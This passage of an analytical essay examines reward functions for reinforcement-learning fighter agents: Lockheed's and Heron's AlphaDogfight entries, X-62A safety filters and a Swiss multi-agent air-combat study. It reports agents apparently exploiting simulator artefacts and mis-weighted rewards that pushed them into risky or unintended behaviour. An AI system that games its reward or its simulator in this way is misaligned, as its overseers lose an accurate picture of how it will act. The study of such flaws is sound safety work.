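Lockheed's agent consists of four trained policies. Three of them can fly the aircraft. The control-zone policy tries to settle behind the opponent, where the opponent can do nothing to shake it off. The aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter concentrate on gun attacks. A high-level policy, the selector, decides ten times a second which of the three is in control. (A Swiss group later built a comparable hierarchy for teams of aircraft.)

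The rewards use seven terms. In the formulas, θ is 0 when the agent's nose points straight at the opponent and 1 when it points directly away. φ is 0 when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 1 when it is directly in front. The closing speed in feet per second is v, and the height in feet is h. The function S(x; k, m) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x passes m.

| Term | Formula | What it encourages |
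|---|---|---|
| Position | (θ − 2)·S(φ; 18, ½) − θ + 1 | Sitting behind the opponent and pointing at it (+1), never in front of it (−1) |
| Closing | (v/500)·[1 − S(φ; 18, ½)]·S(d; 1/500, 2900) | Approaching from behind, with less reward at short range |
| Aim | −θ^λ | Pointing at the opponent |
| Hitting | B·(range factor)·[1 − S(θ; 100,000, 1/180)] | Holding the opponent within 1 degree of the nose |
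| Being hit | −R·(range factor)·S(φ; 800, 178/180) | Staying more than 2 degrees off the opponent's nose |
| Low flight | −4·[1 − S(h; 1/20, 1300)] | Staying above about 1,300 feet |
| Crowding | −2·[1 − S(φ; 18, ½)]·[1 − S(d; 1/50, 800)] | Keeping about 800 feet back when behind |

Where the signs in Pope and colleagues' printed formulas conflict with their verbal descriptions, the table follows the descriptions. As printed, one formula would reward the agent for being hit, and the crowding formula would penalise it for keeping its distance.

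The range factors turn the rewards on and off with distance. For hitting, the factor is S(d; 1/50, 1000) below 1,950 feet and 1 − S(d; 1/50, 2900) above. For being hit, it is S(d; 1/35, 400) below 2,250 feet and 1 − S(d; 1/200, 4100) above. The four policies then combine the terms as follows:

| Policy | Terms besides hitting, being hit and low flight | B, for hitting | R, for being hit |
|---|---|---|---|
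| Control zone | Position, closing, crowding | 3 | 3 |
| Conservative shooter | Aim (λ = 4/9) | 3 | 3 |
| Aggressive shooter | Aim (λ = 4/9) | 4 at 1,000 feet, falling to 2 at 2,900 | 4 at 400 feet, falling to 2 at 4,100 |
| Selector | Aim (λ = 1) | 5 | 5 |

Most of these terms resemble an instructor's advice to a student, such as to get behind the other aircraft, avoid overshooting and watch your height. Fighter pilots helped design the control-zone reward, and experts, including a former pilot, watched recorded fights while the team adjusted the formulas. With three flying policies, Lockheed could set several balances between good position and immediate damage, rather than the one that a single reward would have allowed, and let the selector switch between them during a fight.

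Small differences in the reward formulas produced visibly different flying. The control-zone policy loses a point at every step it spends in front of its opponent. The shooters, whose rewards have no position term, learned to attack from every side, including head on. The two shooters' rewards differ only in how B and R vary with distance, which makes the aggressive shooter more likely to trade a few long-range hits for a damaging shot close in.

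The selector's own reward consists mainly of damage dealt and damage taken. The selector also gives more weight to later rewards than the policies it controls. All four use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but the flying policies take 50 steps a second and the selector takes 10. A reward five seconds away is therefore discounted to about 8% of its value for a flying policy and 61% for the selector.

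Against each opponent in testing, the full agent won at least as often as the best of its policies flying alone. In one variant, Lockheed removed the aim and low-flight terms from the selector's reward, leaving only hits given and taken. That agent won 150 of 300 test fights and lost 59. Of two later versions with the terms restored, one won 179 and lost 60, and the other won 184 and lost 58. The aim term seems to have turned draws into wins without reducing losses, but the team also changed the mix of starting positions, which could account for some of the difference.

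### Why Lockheed's agent broke off early

In the final, Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed by 16 kills to 4. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits than Heron's, but from further away, so each did less damage. Lockheed's agent appeared to stop attacking inside 800 feet and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's kept firing.

Pope and colleagues concluded that they had inadvertently trained the agent to give away near victories, and they suspect two training decisions. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health to provide more practice at shooting, which made it less urgent to finish an opponent off. They also never gave the agent its opponent's remaining health, so it had no information about when one more second of firing would win the fight.

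Their formulas suggest a more direct cause. This is what the conservative shooter's reward gave per step for hitting and for being hit, next to the damage that counted in the contest:

| Distance | Damage per second in the contest | Reward for hitting | Penalty for being hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 0.40 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 feet | 0.80 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 800 feet | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| 600 feet | 0.96 | 0.001 | 3.0 |

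The reward for hitting falls almost to zero at the ranges where a hit does the most damage, while the penalty for being hit is not reduced. The same cut-off applies to all four policies, so the selector could not choose one that had learned to press an attack at those ranges. In a head-on pass at constant speed, 23% of the available damage comes between 800 and 500 feet.

Lockheed had weighted hitting and being hit equally, at 3 and 3 or 5 and 5. A commander who read only those weights would have correctly understood the balance between the two in a fight at 2,000 feet, but not at 800. The trade-off was unintended, and it took either a close reading of the range factors or the loss in the final to reveal it.

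### Heron's attack and the two 5–0 results

Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. It scored 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times.

On 20 August 2020, Heron's agent fought an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. The agent won 5–0 in front of an online audience. Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset, never hit the agent's aircraft. He lost the first four fights quickly but lasted longer in the fifth, when he turned hard away from the agent's nose.

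Pope and colleagues explain that all four finalists could play a best-of-five match against a graduate of the same course as Banger, and that Lockheed's agent won its match 5–0. Secondary accounts tend to merge this record with Heron's, and public reports such as Host (2020), in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*, present the match against a pilot as the tournament winner's prize. Lockheed's agent fired from head on and from the side, and took advantage when the pilot gave up the control zone. Heron's agent beat Banger mostly through quick kills as the two aircraft first met.

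### A flawed reward, a flawed simulator or a sound tactic?

Human pilots are not allowed to fly like this in training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Air Force instructions forbid them to pass within 500 feet of each other and limit the angles from which they may fire the gun. Banger began by following those rules and said afterwards that the agent didn't have to. The distance rule prevents accidents, but it also matters in combat, according to the Center for Public Integrity, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the debris and wreck an engine.

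The head-on attack was not reward exploitation, because Heron was trying to win the contest and the attack won it. But the contest's score left out the danger of near misses, which the Air Force cares about. Under the rules Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft loses health only to the gun or by flying too low, so there is no penalty for a near miss. The gun is most damaging at 500 feet. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,000 miles per hour cover that distance in a third of a second, so an agent that holds its aim until that range will pass very close to its opponent. Lockheed's shooters also learned head-on attacks, under a different reward, which suggests that the contest's scoring favoured such attacks.

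The reward also determined how much risk Heron's agent accepted. Ben Bell, Heron's senior machine-learning engineer, said in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that the agent gave equal emphasis to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. It would attack if it saw a 51% chance of a kill as the aircraft closed on equal terms. If every such attack destroys one of the two aircraft, the thresholds are the same as for RAND's aircraft. The threshold is 50% when the penalty for a loss equals the reward for a kill, which matches Bell's description, and 80% when the penalty is four times the reward. Heron's success rate against Lockheed was exactly 80%, so a commander who valued an aircraft at more than four kills should have refused those fights, even though Heron won them easily. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to weight its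 own safety more heavily.

The evidence for a flaw in the simulation is stronger. The attack works only with extremely accurate aim, and Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) quotes Justin Mock, a DARPA commentator at the event, on the agent's "superhuman aiming ability". A cone that extends 1 degree to either side of the nose is about 52 feet in radius at 3,000 feet, but only 9 feet at 500. An error of 10 or 15 feet in the opponent's measured position would hardly matter at long range but would spoil the close-range shots, which are the most valuable. The simulated aircraft had no such error. DeMay and colleagues list perfect state information among the contest's unrealistic features, and Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet* quotes Banger calling the setting a "precise, pristine environment".

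Lockheed's team discovered by accident how sensitive such fights can be when it ran its agent on a different type of graphics processor. The agent's outputs changed by roughly a millionth, and these differences, compounding 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team trained all the policies on rounded numbers to remove the problem. The episode shows that nobody had tested the agent with imperfect sensors, though not that it would win less often on average with them.

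Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot who managed the trials for DARPA, told The Next Web that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed" and that the agent might have exploited a digital artefact the organisers had not considered. He also said that pilots never trust simulation alone (Fortune, 2020).

The argument for the tactic is that an uncrewed aircraft can take risks that a pilot can't. Bell argued that a manoeuvre can frighten pilots and still be effective. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology at the think tank New America, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI-flown aircraft could be sacrificed to protect human pilots. Cheap drones that fought like this would be worth having at four kills per loss, the ratio achieved against the second-best agent in the contest.

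But that ratio comes from a simulator without debris. If one in four of Heron's 16 kills against Lockheed had also destroyed the attacker, Heron's losses would have risen from 4 to 8 and the ratio would have fallen to 2 to 1. Sensor error would lower it further. The head-on attack is best described as a sound tactic under the contest's scoring, with an exchange rate that Heron knew about and could change. Its apparent efficiency probably depends on what the simulator left out. The obvious test would be to retrain the agent with noisy sensors, collisions and debris. If it still attacked head on and still won, the tactic would merit serious consideration for expendable aircraft.

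### Safety limits on the X-62A

ACE moved its agents from simulators to a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, in December 2022. The VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight software, with safety pilots aboard. In the first flights the agents fought simulated opponents, and DARPA (2023) acknowledged some differences from the simulation results.

An agent trained like Heron's was not ready to fly a real jet. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that ACE's simulated agents had beaten human pilots five times out of five before anyone trained them to follow combat training rules or avoid breaking the aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, engineers added structural limits before live flight, and in training they rewarded the agents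 for correct behaviour and corrected them otherwise.

Other rewards can outweigh a limit that exists only as a penalty, as with RAND's penalty for flying away. Lockheed's selector earned 5 points per step for hitting its opponent and lost at most 4 for flying too low, so a shot from 1,200 feet still gained points overall. The version Lockheed entered in the final never lost a test fight by flying too low, but nothing in its reward ruled that out. Real aircraft need firmer protection. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes "knock-it-off" criteria for the company's X-62A flights, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

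Separate software can also override the agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) presents a safety filter and tests it in a simulation of the X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The filter repeatedly calculates where the aircraft would go if it began a backup manoeuvre immediately, and modifies the network's commands as needed to keep a safe escape available. Since the filter does not depend on the reward, a larger reward for a kill cannot weaken it. Its safety guarantee does depend on how accurately it models the aircraft.

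*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights of a related system on the real X-62A in September 2024. The system blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller and passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because a human flew those tests, they show that the filter can restrain a determined pilot, but not how a trained agent would fight while the filter constantly corrected its commands. An agent trained without the filter may keep attempting attacks that the filter does not allow.

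The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's own "safety trip" system with letting engineers revise an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. If the aircraft's safety depended on the agent's reward, engineers would have to check it again after every revision.

### What the X-62A has flown

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for two weeks, flying defensively at first and then making nose-to-nose attacks. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, twenty times the distance of Heron's closest passes. The safety pilots never had to take over during the 21 flights between December 2022 and that September, and according to a DARPA video cited in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials refused to say how often the AI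 won. The dogfights are good evidence that engineers can keep such an agent within limits, but they don't show whether Heron's tactic would work in the air. Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, also pointed out that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, partly because its reasoning can be opaque.

The 2025 project Have Remy trained agents to evade missiles in simulations with randomly varied flight dynamics, so that the agents would not depend on one simulator's details. Aerospace America describes about half a dozen live flights against simulated missiles, in which the crew took control whenever an agent exceeded its safety parameters. In one flight, to go left, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Participants judged that the agents had transferred successfully from simulation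 to the aircraft, though pilots did not recognise some of the manoeuvres as standard ways to avoid a missile.

The AlphaDogfight simulator gave agents perfect information instead of sensor data, and until recently the X-62A lacked such data too. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed real sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things missing from its tests. The Air Force filled part of this gap in April 2026, when agents used data from an infrared sensor pod to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). The target was a T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Reaching an intercept position takes far less precision than holding a gun within one degree of a turning fighter, so the flights do not show how much perfect information helped Heron's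 agent.

Work with several aircraft has gone furthest in simulation. TWZ's *AI That Bested Air Force Pilot In Digital Dogfights Headed For L-39* reports that in 2021 ACE ran simulated fights of two aircraft against one and added a missile to the gun. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an operational-type F-16 with a conversion kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. The agency plans to use a group of these aircraft in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, which is meant to lead to human pilots directing teams of uncrewed aircraft in combat beyond visual range. At the time, live flights with several AI-controlled aircraft were still to come.

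## A Swiss air-combat study that tested its own rewards

Lockheed's team changed its selector's reward and its mix of starting positions at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. A Swiss group, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), made cleaner comparisons in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams of simulated fighters under several versions of the same reward and reported how the teams fought under each, including the versions that led to worse results than the original. The group works at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, and at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency.

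### Two aircraft types and three kinds of policy

The group built a two-dimensional simulator. All aircraft fly at the same height, and the program updates only their speed and direction, typically every 0.1 seconds. Both aircraft types derive from the French Rafale fighter, with different strengths:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest turn | 5° per second | 3.5° per second |
| Speed | 100 to 900 knots | 100 to 600 knots |
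| Cannon range | 2 km | 4.5 km |
| Cannon cone | 10° | 7° |
| Cannon hit probability | 70% | 85% |
| Rockets | Yes | No |

A rocket always destroys an aircraft it reaches. Collisions have no effect, because the simulator removes an aircraft only when a cannon or rocket hits it or when it leaves the map.

Each aircraft type has a fight policy and an escape policy, which all aircraft of that type share. A high-level policy orders each aircraft either to escape or to attack one of its two nearest opponents. The matching lower-level policy then flies the aircraft for up to ten steps before the next order.

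The fight policy learns in five stages. Its opponents first hover in place, then move at random, then follow a script that attacks the nearest aircraft, and finally use policies from earlier stages. The lower-level policies train two against two, with one aircraft of each type per team, and the high-level policy trains three against three. The group ran 1,000 test fights for each comparison. A team wins by destroying all its opponents and loses when it has no aircraft left. Any other result is a draw.

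### Kills per aircraft lost

An aircraft under the fight policy earns between 1 and 2 points for a kill, with more for an attack from behind. It loses 2 points if an opponent shoots it down, 2 if it shoots down a teammate and 5 if it leaves the map.

One kill and one own loss therefore total between −1 and 0, and two kills and one own loss total between 0 and +2. Selmonaj and colleagues wanted failures to outweigh kills and considered it counterproductive for an aircraft to fail and still finish with a positive total. Their reward values prevent this after a single kill, but an aircraft that shoots down both opponents before it is lost can still finish with a positive total.

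The value of a kill relative to a loss also depends on the angle of attack. In a duel that always destroys exactly one of the two aircraft, attacking has a positive expected return above a 50% chance of success if the kill is worth 2 points, and above 67% if it is worth 1. The reward thus discourages the evenly matched head-on attacks that Heron's agent made. Even so, in one set of tests, most of the fights that the agents lost involved two aircraft facing each other and firing at the same time, with equal chances. At even odds and 1 point for the kill, such a pass returns −0.5 on average. But an aircraft that turns away at that point shows its tail to the opponent and risks the full 2 points, so firing may have been the better choice.

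Discounting further reduces the weight of losses. The group used γ = 0.95 in training, which shrinks a penalty 100 steps away to 0.6% of its nominal value, compared with 37% for γ = 0.99. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds. If an aircraft goes down 14 steps (1.4 seconds) after a kill, the loss subtracts 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98 points, from the return at the moment of the kill. Even the least valuable kill is worth more than that.

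The penalty for leaving the map is the largest of the three, at two and a half times the penalty for being shot down. The group expected aircraft to leave the map less often than they failed in other ways, so it raised this penalty so that it would still influence training. The relative sizes of the penalties therefore don't reflect how a commander would rank the outcomes.

### The ammunition term

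The published formula for a kill has two parts:

kill reward = α + (c_max − c_rem) / c_max

Here α is close to 1 when the attacker is directly behind its opponent and close to 0 when it is in front. c_max is the ammunition an aircraft can carry, and c_rem is what it has left, so the fraction is the share already used. Selmonaj and colleagues write that they included it to encourage efficiency, but it increases the reward for a kill when the aircraft has fired more rounds. An aircraft that carries 200 rounds earns an extra 0.1 for a kill after firing 20 of them and an extra 0.9 after firing 180.

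This may be a misprint. If so, it was already in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, which has the same term with the same sign. Both papers also state that the kill reward ranges from 1 to 2, but the formula and that range can't both be right, because two terms that each range from 0 to 1 would give a sum between 0 and 2.

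The documentation of the group's public code, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2023), *hhmarl 2D*, lists the order of training and the main settings but no reward formulas, so it is uncertain which ammunition term the agents trained on. The exchange rates above rely on the stated range of 1 to 2. The documentation also differs from the papers on the last training stage. In the documentation, the opponents use the policies from stages three and four and the escape policy, rather than the policies from stages one to four.

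If training used the printed formula, an aircraft would have little reason to delay a kill to waste ammunition. Assuming one round per step, each extra round adds 0.005 points, while the delay takes 5% off a kill worth at least 1 point. Firing during the approach, however, would add points without delaying the kill. An aircraft that fired constantly for 100 steps on its way to a kill would gain half a point and endanger any teammate in front of it. The number of rounds fired per kill in recorded fights would be a good indication of which version the agents learned from.

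The group has since dropped the term. In a three-dimensional follow-up with more realistic flight, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, subtract 0.1 points for every shot. They changed the other prices too:

| | Fight policy, 2023 | Fight policy, 2025 | Attack policy in 3D, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
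| Kill | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 10 |
| Own loss | No penalty | −2 | −5 |
| Shooting down a teammate | −2 | −2 | No penalty listed |
| Leaving the map | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Chance of success that makes a duel worthwhile | Any | 50% to 67% | 33% to 83% |

The last row again assumes that a duel destroys exactly one aircraft, and it ignores the penalty for shots. Under the 2023 rewards, an aircraft that went down lost only the reward for kills it might have made later. The 3D policy has a larger penalty for its own loss than either predecessor, but the reward for a kill from directly behind an opponent rose even more, so an attack from there needs only a one-in-three chance of success to be worthwhile. None of the three papers relates these numbers to an aircraft's value to an air force.

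### Friendly fire

The basic fight reward penalises the aircraft that shoots down a teammate but not the victim. In one variant, Selmonaj and colleagues also took 2 points from the victim, hoping to make the agents more careful. Friendly kills fell, but kills of opponents and losses to opponents also fell slightly, and noticeably more fights ended in draws. The group concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance, and kept the original reward.

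The extra penalty was an indirect way to make the shooter more careful. Each team in these two-against-two fights had one aircraft of each type, and the two types have separate policies, though their networks share one layer. Penalizing a type 2 victim therefore mainly changes the type 2 policy, but the aircraft that fired was type 1. The victim's policy can learn to keep out of its teammate's line of fire. Teams that spread out for this reason would put less pressure on any one opponent, which would fit the rise in draws. Doubling the shooter's penalty would have tested more directly whether the agents could hold their fire without becoming too cautious.

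The choice between the two rewards also depended on how the group measured success. A team that destroys all its opponents wins even if it has shot down one of its own aircraft, so friendly kills count against a reward only when they make the team lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stricter reward prevented 20 friendly kills in 1,000 fights and gave up 40 wins. Keeping the original reward would then mean valuing a teammate at less than two wins. Many commanders would accept that for cheap drones, but few would if the teammate had a pilot on board. The designers made this trade-off when they decided which reward to keep, and it is not written in the reward function.

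### Sharing half of a teammate's reward

Selmonaj and colleagues also tested whether sharing rewards would improve cooperation, using a variant in which each aircraft received its own reward plus half of what its teammates earned. If one aircraft in a pair shot down both opponents, the other would receive between 1 and 2 points without taking any risk, as much as for a kill of its own. This variant gave the worst test results of the three fight rewards.

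Under individual rewards, both types averaged about 1 point in training. With shared rewards, type 1 scored higher and type 2 lower. The group sees this as a credit assignment problem and suspects that type 2 was becoming a "lazy agent", one that learns to do little because its teammates earn the shared reward for it.

The training scores are hard to interpret because they may include the shared half. If they do, two aircraft that fought exactly as before would each score 1.5 instead of 1, so type 1's rise might reflect no improvement, and type 2's fall would be worse than it looks. Type 2 may have done worse because type 1, which is faster and carries rockets, reaches the opponents first. Type 2 would then learn mostly from rewards that its own actions did not affect. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from laziness. Sharing is off by default in the public code.

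### Paying aircraft to keep their distance

The escape policy's reward consists only of penalties: 2 points for being shot down, 2 for shooting down a teammate and 5 for leaving the map. The best possible return is zero, which an aircraft gets by surviving. Similar penalties kept RAND's aircraft away from the missile site they had to attack, but an aircraft using the escape policy is supposed to stay away.

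Selmonaj and colleagues tested two rewards for keeping a distance from opponents. The first added 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 km from opponents and subtracted 0.1 for every step within 6 km. The second was the same, except that the bonus applied only above 600 knots and the penalty only below 300 knots. In training against scripted opponents, aircraft survived slightly longer with the original penalties than with either distance reward. In the tests that followed, both distance rewards led to more defeats. The version with the speed condition did worse, and recordings showed its faster aircraft leaving the map more often.

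The group's explanation is that the payments made destruction affordable. Twenty paid steps add up to 2 points, which cancels the penalty for being shot down, and a training episode lasts up to 300 steps. Discounting shortens this to about 14 steps. With γ = 0.95, n paid steps are worth

0.1 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) / 0.05 = 2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

and a loss immediately after them subtracts 2 × 0.95ⁿ. The two amounts are equal when 0.95ⁿ is one half, which happens between the 13th and 14th steps.

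An aircraft with a positive total would earn even more by surviving, so the total alone gives it no reason to get shot down. The harm comes from the risks it will take to start collecting reward sooner. Suppose one aircraft races straight for the edge, gets beyond 13 km at once and leaves the map 50 steps later. Another manoeuvres more carefully, takes ten steps longer to reach that distance and then survives the whole episode.

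| | Return with distance payments | Return with penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Races away and leaves the map | 1.46 | −0.38 |
| Takes longer and survives | 1.20 | 0 |

The payments reverse the ranking, because an early bonus outweighs a large penalty that is 50 steps away.

The bonus also requires a speed above 600 knots, and faster aircraft need more room to turn. At 900 knots and a turn rate of 5° per second, an aircraft needs more than 10 km of width to turn around, on a training map 30 km wide. At 300 knots it needs about 3.5 km. Type 2 aircraft can never earn the bonus because their top speed is 600 knots.

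This behaviour may be less of a problem outside the simulator. A real aircraft that outruns its pursuers and leaves the area has escaped, but the simulator counts it as destroyed. Some of the defeats may therefore be due to an artificial boundary rather than poor flying.

The test also does not rule out smaller payments. In 2023, Selmonaj and colleagues had used 0.01 points per step, without a penalty for being shot down. At that rate, the payments over a whole episode add up to at most 0.2 points after discounting. In the example above, the aircraft that races away would then score −0.20 and the careful one +0.12, so the careful one would correctly score higher.

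In the 3D follow-up, Selmonaj and colleagues reward the change in distance at each step, divided by the size of the map. Gains and losses in distance cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so an aircraft can earn only about 1 point in total from distance, however long it stays away, and it loses 5 for being shot down. Like Fu and Yang's progress reward, the formula omits the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, this leaves a bonus of roughly 0.005 points per step at the greatest distances, a twentieth of the per-step reward that failed. The group did not test this reward against other escape rewards, so only the arithmetic suggests that it works better.

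The 0.1-point reward may also have distorted a different comparison. To show the value of a hierarchy, Selmonaj and colleagues trained a single policy to fight and escape without orders. They gave it the fight rewards plus 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 km from the enemy. Staying away for a whole episode earns 2 points after discounting, as much as the best possible kill, without the danger. The single policy fought worse than the hierarchy, but the distance reward would probably have made it fight badly anyway. It also skipped the graded training stages.

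### The high-level policy and its bonus

The high-level policy receives 1 point for a kill, loses 1 when one of its own aircraft is shot down, and loses 2 when one leaves the map. Selmonaj and colleagues added a small bonus for sensible orders. The policy gains 0.1 points for ordering an attack on an opponent that is within 5 km and less than 15° off the aircraft's nose. It gains the same for ordering an escape when an opponent within 5 km is pointed at the aircraft and the aircraft is facing elsewhere. It loses 0.1 points for ordering an attack on an opponent that is already out of the fight.

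The group gives two accounts of what else this reward contains. Where it defines the reward, it states that the penalty for friendly kills is left out. Where it outlines the training procedure, it states that the high-level policy learns from the sum of the high-level and lower-level rewards, as the 2023 paper also does. The two accounts imply different priorities (the second column assumes that the aircraft is under the fight policy):

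| | High-level reward alone | With fight rewards added |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Own loss | −1 | −3 |
| Shooting down a teammate | 0 | −2 |
| Leaving the map | −2 | −7 |
| Chance of success that makes a duel worthwhile | 50% | 50% to 60% |

If the first account is right, the high-level policy can send two aircraft at the same opponent without a penalty if one hits its partner, although the aircraft that was hit may still count as an ordinary loss. The high-level policy also trades aircraft one for one, while the fight policy was trained on a reward under which such a trade usually loses points. The fight policy is fixed at this stage, so the high-level policy can send it into fights that the fight policy's own reward would have discouraged.

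In the group's best configuration, the bonus raised the share of attack orders from 82.2% to 87.1%. Wins rose from 55.9% to 63.7%, losses fell from 20.2% to 16.2% and draws fell from 23.9% to 20.1%.

The bonus for good positions does not seem to have led to stalling, since stalling would have produced more draws and draws became less common. Stalling was a risk because the high-level policy makes a new decision whenever an aircraft is well placed to attack, so it might collect the bonus at every step while the position lasts. Ten such steps would equal the reward for a kill. The circling drone similarly earned more by staying near its target than by attacking it. The hierarchy probably helped prevent stalling, because the high-level policy only chooses which order to give, and the fight policy's training rewards closing in and shooting.

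The same bonus had mixed effects elsewhere. The group trained the high-level policy with and without the bonus in each of eight configurations. In half of them, the policy commands one aircraft at a time, and in the other half, a single network observes and directs the whole team. The policy observes either two or three opponents per aircraft, and it either picks the target or leaves the aircraft to attack the nearest opponent.

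| Orders for | Opponents seen | Picks the target | Wins without and with bonus | Attack orders without and with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | 2 | Yes | 55.9% → 63.7% | 82.2% → 87.1% |
| One aircraft | 2 | No | 48.9% → 53.5% | 69.3% → 71.1% |
| One aircraft | 3 | Yes | 47.4% → 48.2% | 91.2% → 84.9% |
| One aircraft | 3 | No | 42.7% → 43.3% | 75.9% → 76.5% |
| Whole team | 2 | Yes | 60.6% → 59.1% | 82.1% → 88.9% |
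| Whole team | 2 | No | 54.3% → 53.4% | 77.3% → 78.7% |
| Whole team | 3 | Yes | 55.5% → 59.9% | 84.8% → 93.7% |
| Whole team | 3 | No | 42.7% → 48.8% | 68.4% → 72.3% |

With 1,000 test fights per configuration, differences of less than about four percentage points could be chance. The four larger differences in wins are all improvements. Selmonaj and colleagues write that the bonus did not help the network that directs the whole team, but their figures support this only when the network's input covers two opponents. They give one result per configuration, so luck in training could also explain some of the variation.

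More attack orders did not reliably bring more wins. The network that directs the whole team and sees two opponents ordered attacks much more often with the bonus but won no more fights. The gain in the best configuration may therefore come more from better timing than from more frequent attacks.

The share of attack orders is also a doubtful measure of aggression, because it depends on which orders are available. When the high-level policy can choose between two targets, two of its three possible orders are attacks, so a policy choosing at random would attack 67% of the time. Without a choice of target, it would attack 50% of the time. In policies trained with the bonus, adding the choice of target raised the share of attack orders from 71.1% to 87.1%, a far larger change than the bonus itself produced.

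The training algorithm also affects how the agents fight. In the 3D follow-up, Selmonaj and colleagues trained high-level policies on the same reward with two algorithms, PPO and a newer, related algorithm called SPO (simple policy optimization). In three-against-three fights, the SPO policy chose its most aggressive option 76% of the time and won 90% of fights. The PPO policy chose it 56% of the time, more often had aircraft get behind an opponent first, and won 88%. The reward and win rates alone would not reveal this difference in style.

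Aircraft ordered to attack did not always do so. Selmonaj and colleagues saw some flee under the fight policy, sometimes when their team heavily outnumbered the enemy, and attributed this to too little training in lopsided fights. The individual reward may also have contributed. If five aircraft face one opponent and each has an equal chance of getting the kill, joining the attack is worth at most 0.4 points on average to each aircraft, and a 20% risk of being shot down would cancel that. This could explain why aircraft hung back, but not why some flew off the map, which carried a 5-point penalty.

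The win rates give little indication of how many aircraft a team lost. In the best configuration, a three-aircraft team could have lost between zero and two aircraft in each fight it won or drew. The published wins, losses and draws are consistent with anywhere from 0.9 to 5.4 opponents destroyed per aircraft lost. A commander deciding whether to use such a team would need to know the actual ratio, which can't be worked out from the high-level reward, where one loss cancels out one kill.

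### A flat sky and perfect information

The two-dimensional simulator probably distorts the friendly-fire results more than any others. With every aircraft at the same height, none can pass above or below a teammate's line of fire. The cannons also reach 2 and 4.5 km, compared with 3,000 feet (0.9 km) in the AlphaDogfight Trials, so a teammate can get in the way over a much longer distance. Both features make accidental hits more likely than in real air combat. But the agents can always distinguish teammates from enemies, so mistaken identity never causes friendly fire. A more realistic setting could therefore shift the balance between friendly kills and draws in either direction.

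Exact information also makes it easier to time an escape. The high-level policy uses exact data on whether an opponent's nose is within 15° of the aircraft to earn its bonus for ordering a retreat, and the escape policy always receives the positions and headings of its two nearest opponents. Neither policy has to deal with undetected opponents or sensor errors. Even so, in teams of up to three, the escape policy kept all its aircraft alive in only a little over half of its fights against the fully trained fight policy.

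The follow-up adds height and realistic flight dynamics for two real aircraft, the F-16 and the A-4 Skyhawk. It does less to prevent friendly fire. The lower-level policies train one against one and observe only their own aircraft and the nearest enemy, so they cannot detect a teammate in front of the gun. The high-level policy does observe the nearest friendly aircraft, but Selmonaj and colleagues list no penalty at either level for shooting it down.

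The lack of a penalty for shooting down friendly aircraft will matter more once people fly in the same teams as the agents. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected similar agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. People in a cockpit can fly with or against the agents there. The researchers want the agents to support people rather than act autonomously where lives are at stake. If the cannon can hit friendly aircraft, an agent trained on the published 3D rewards would lose no points for shooting down the person it was supporting.

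## Reward weights in recent cooperative air-combat and swarm studies

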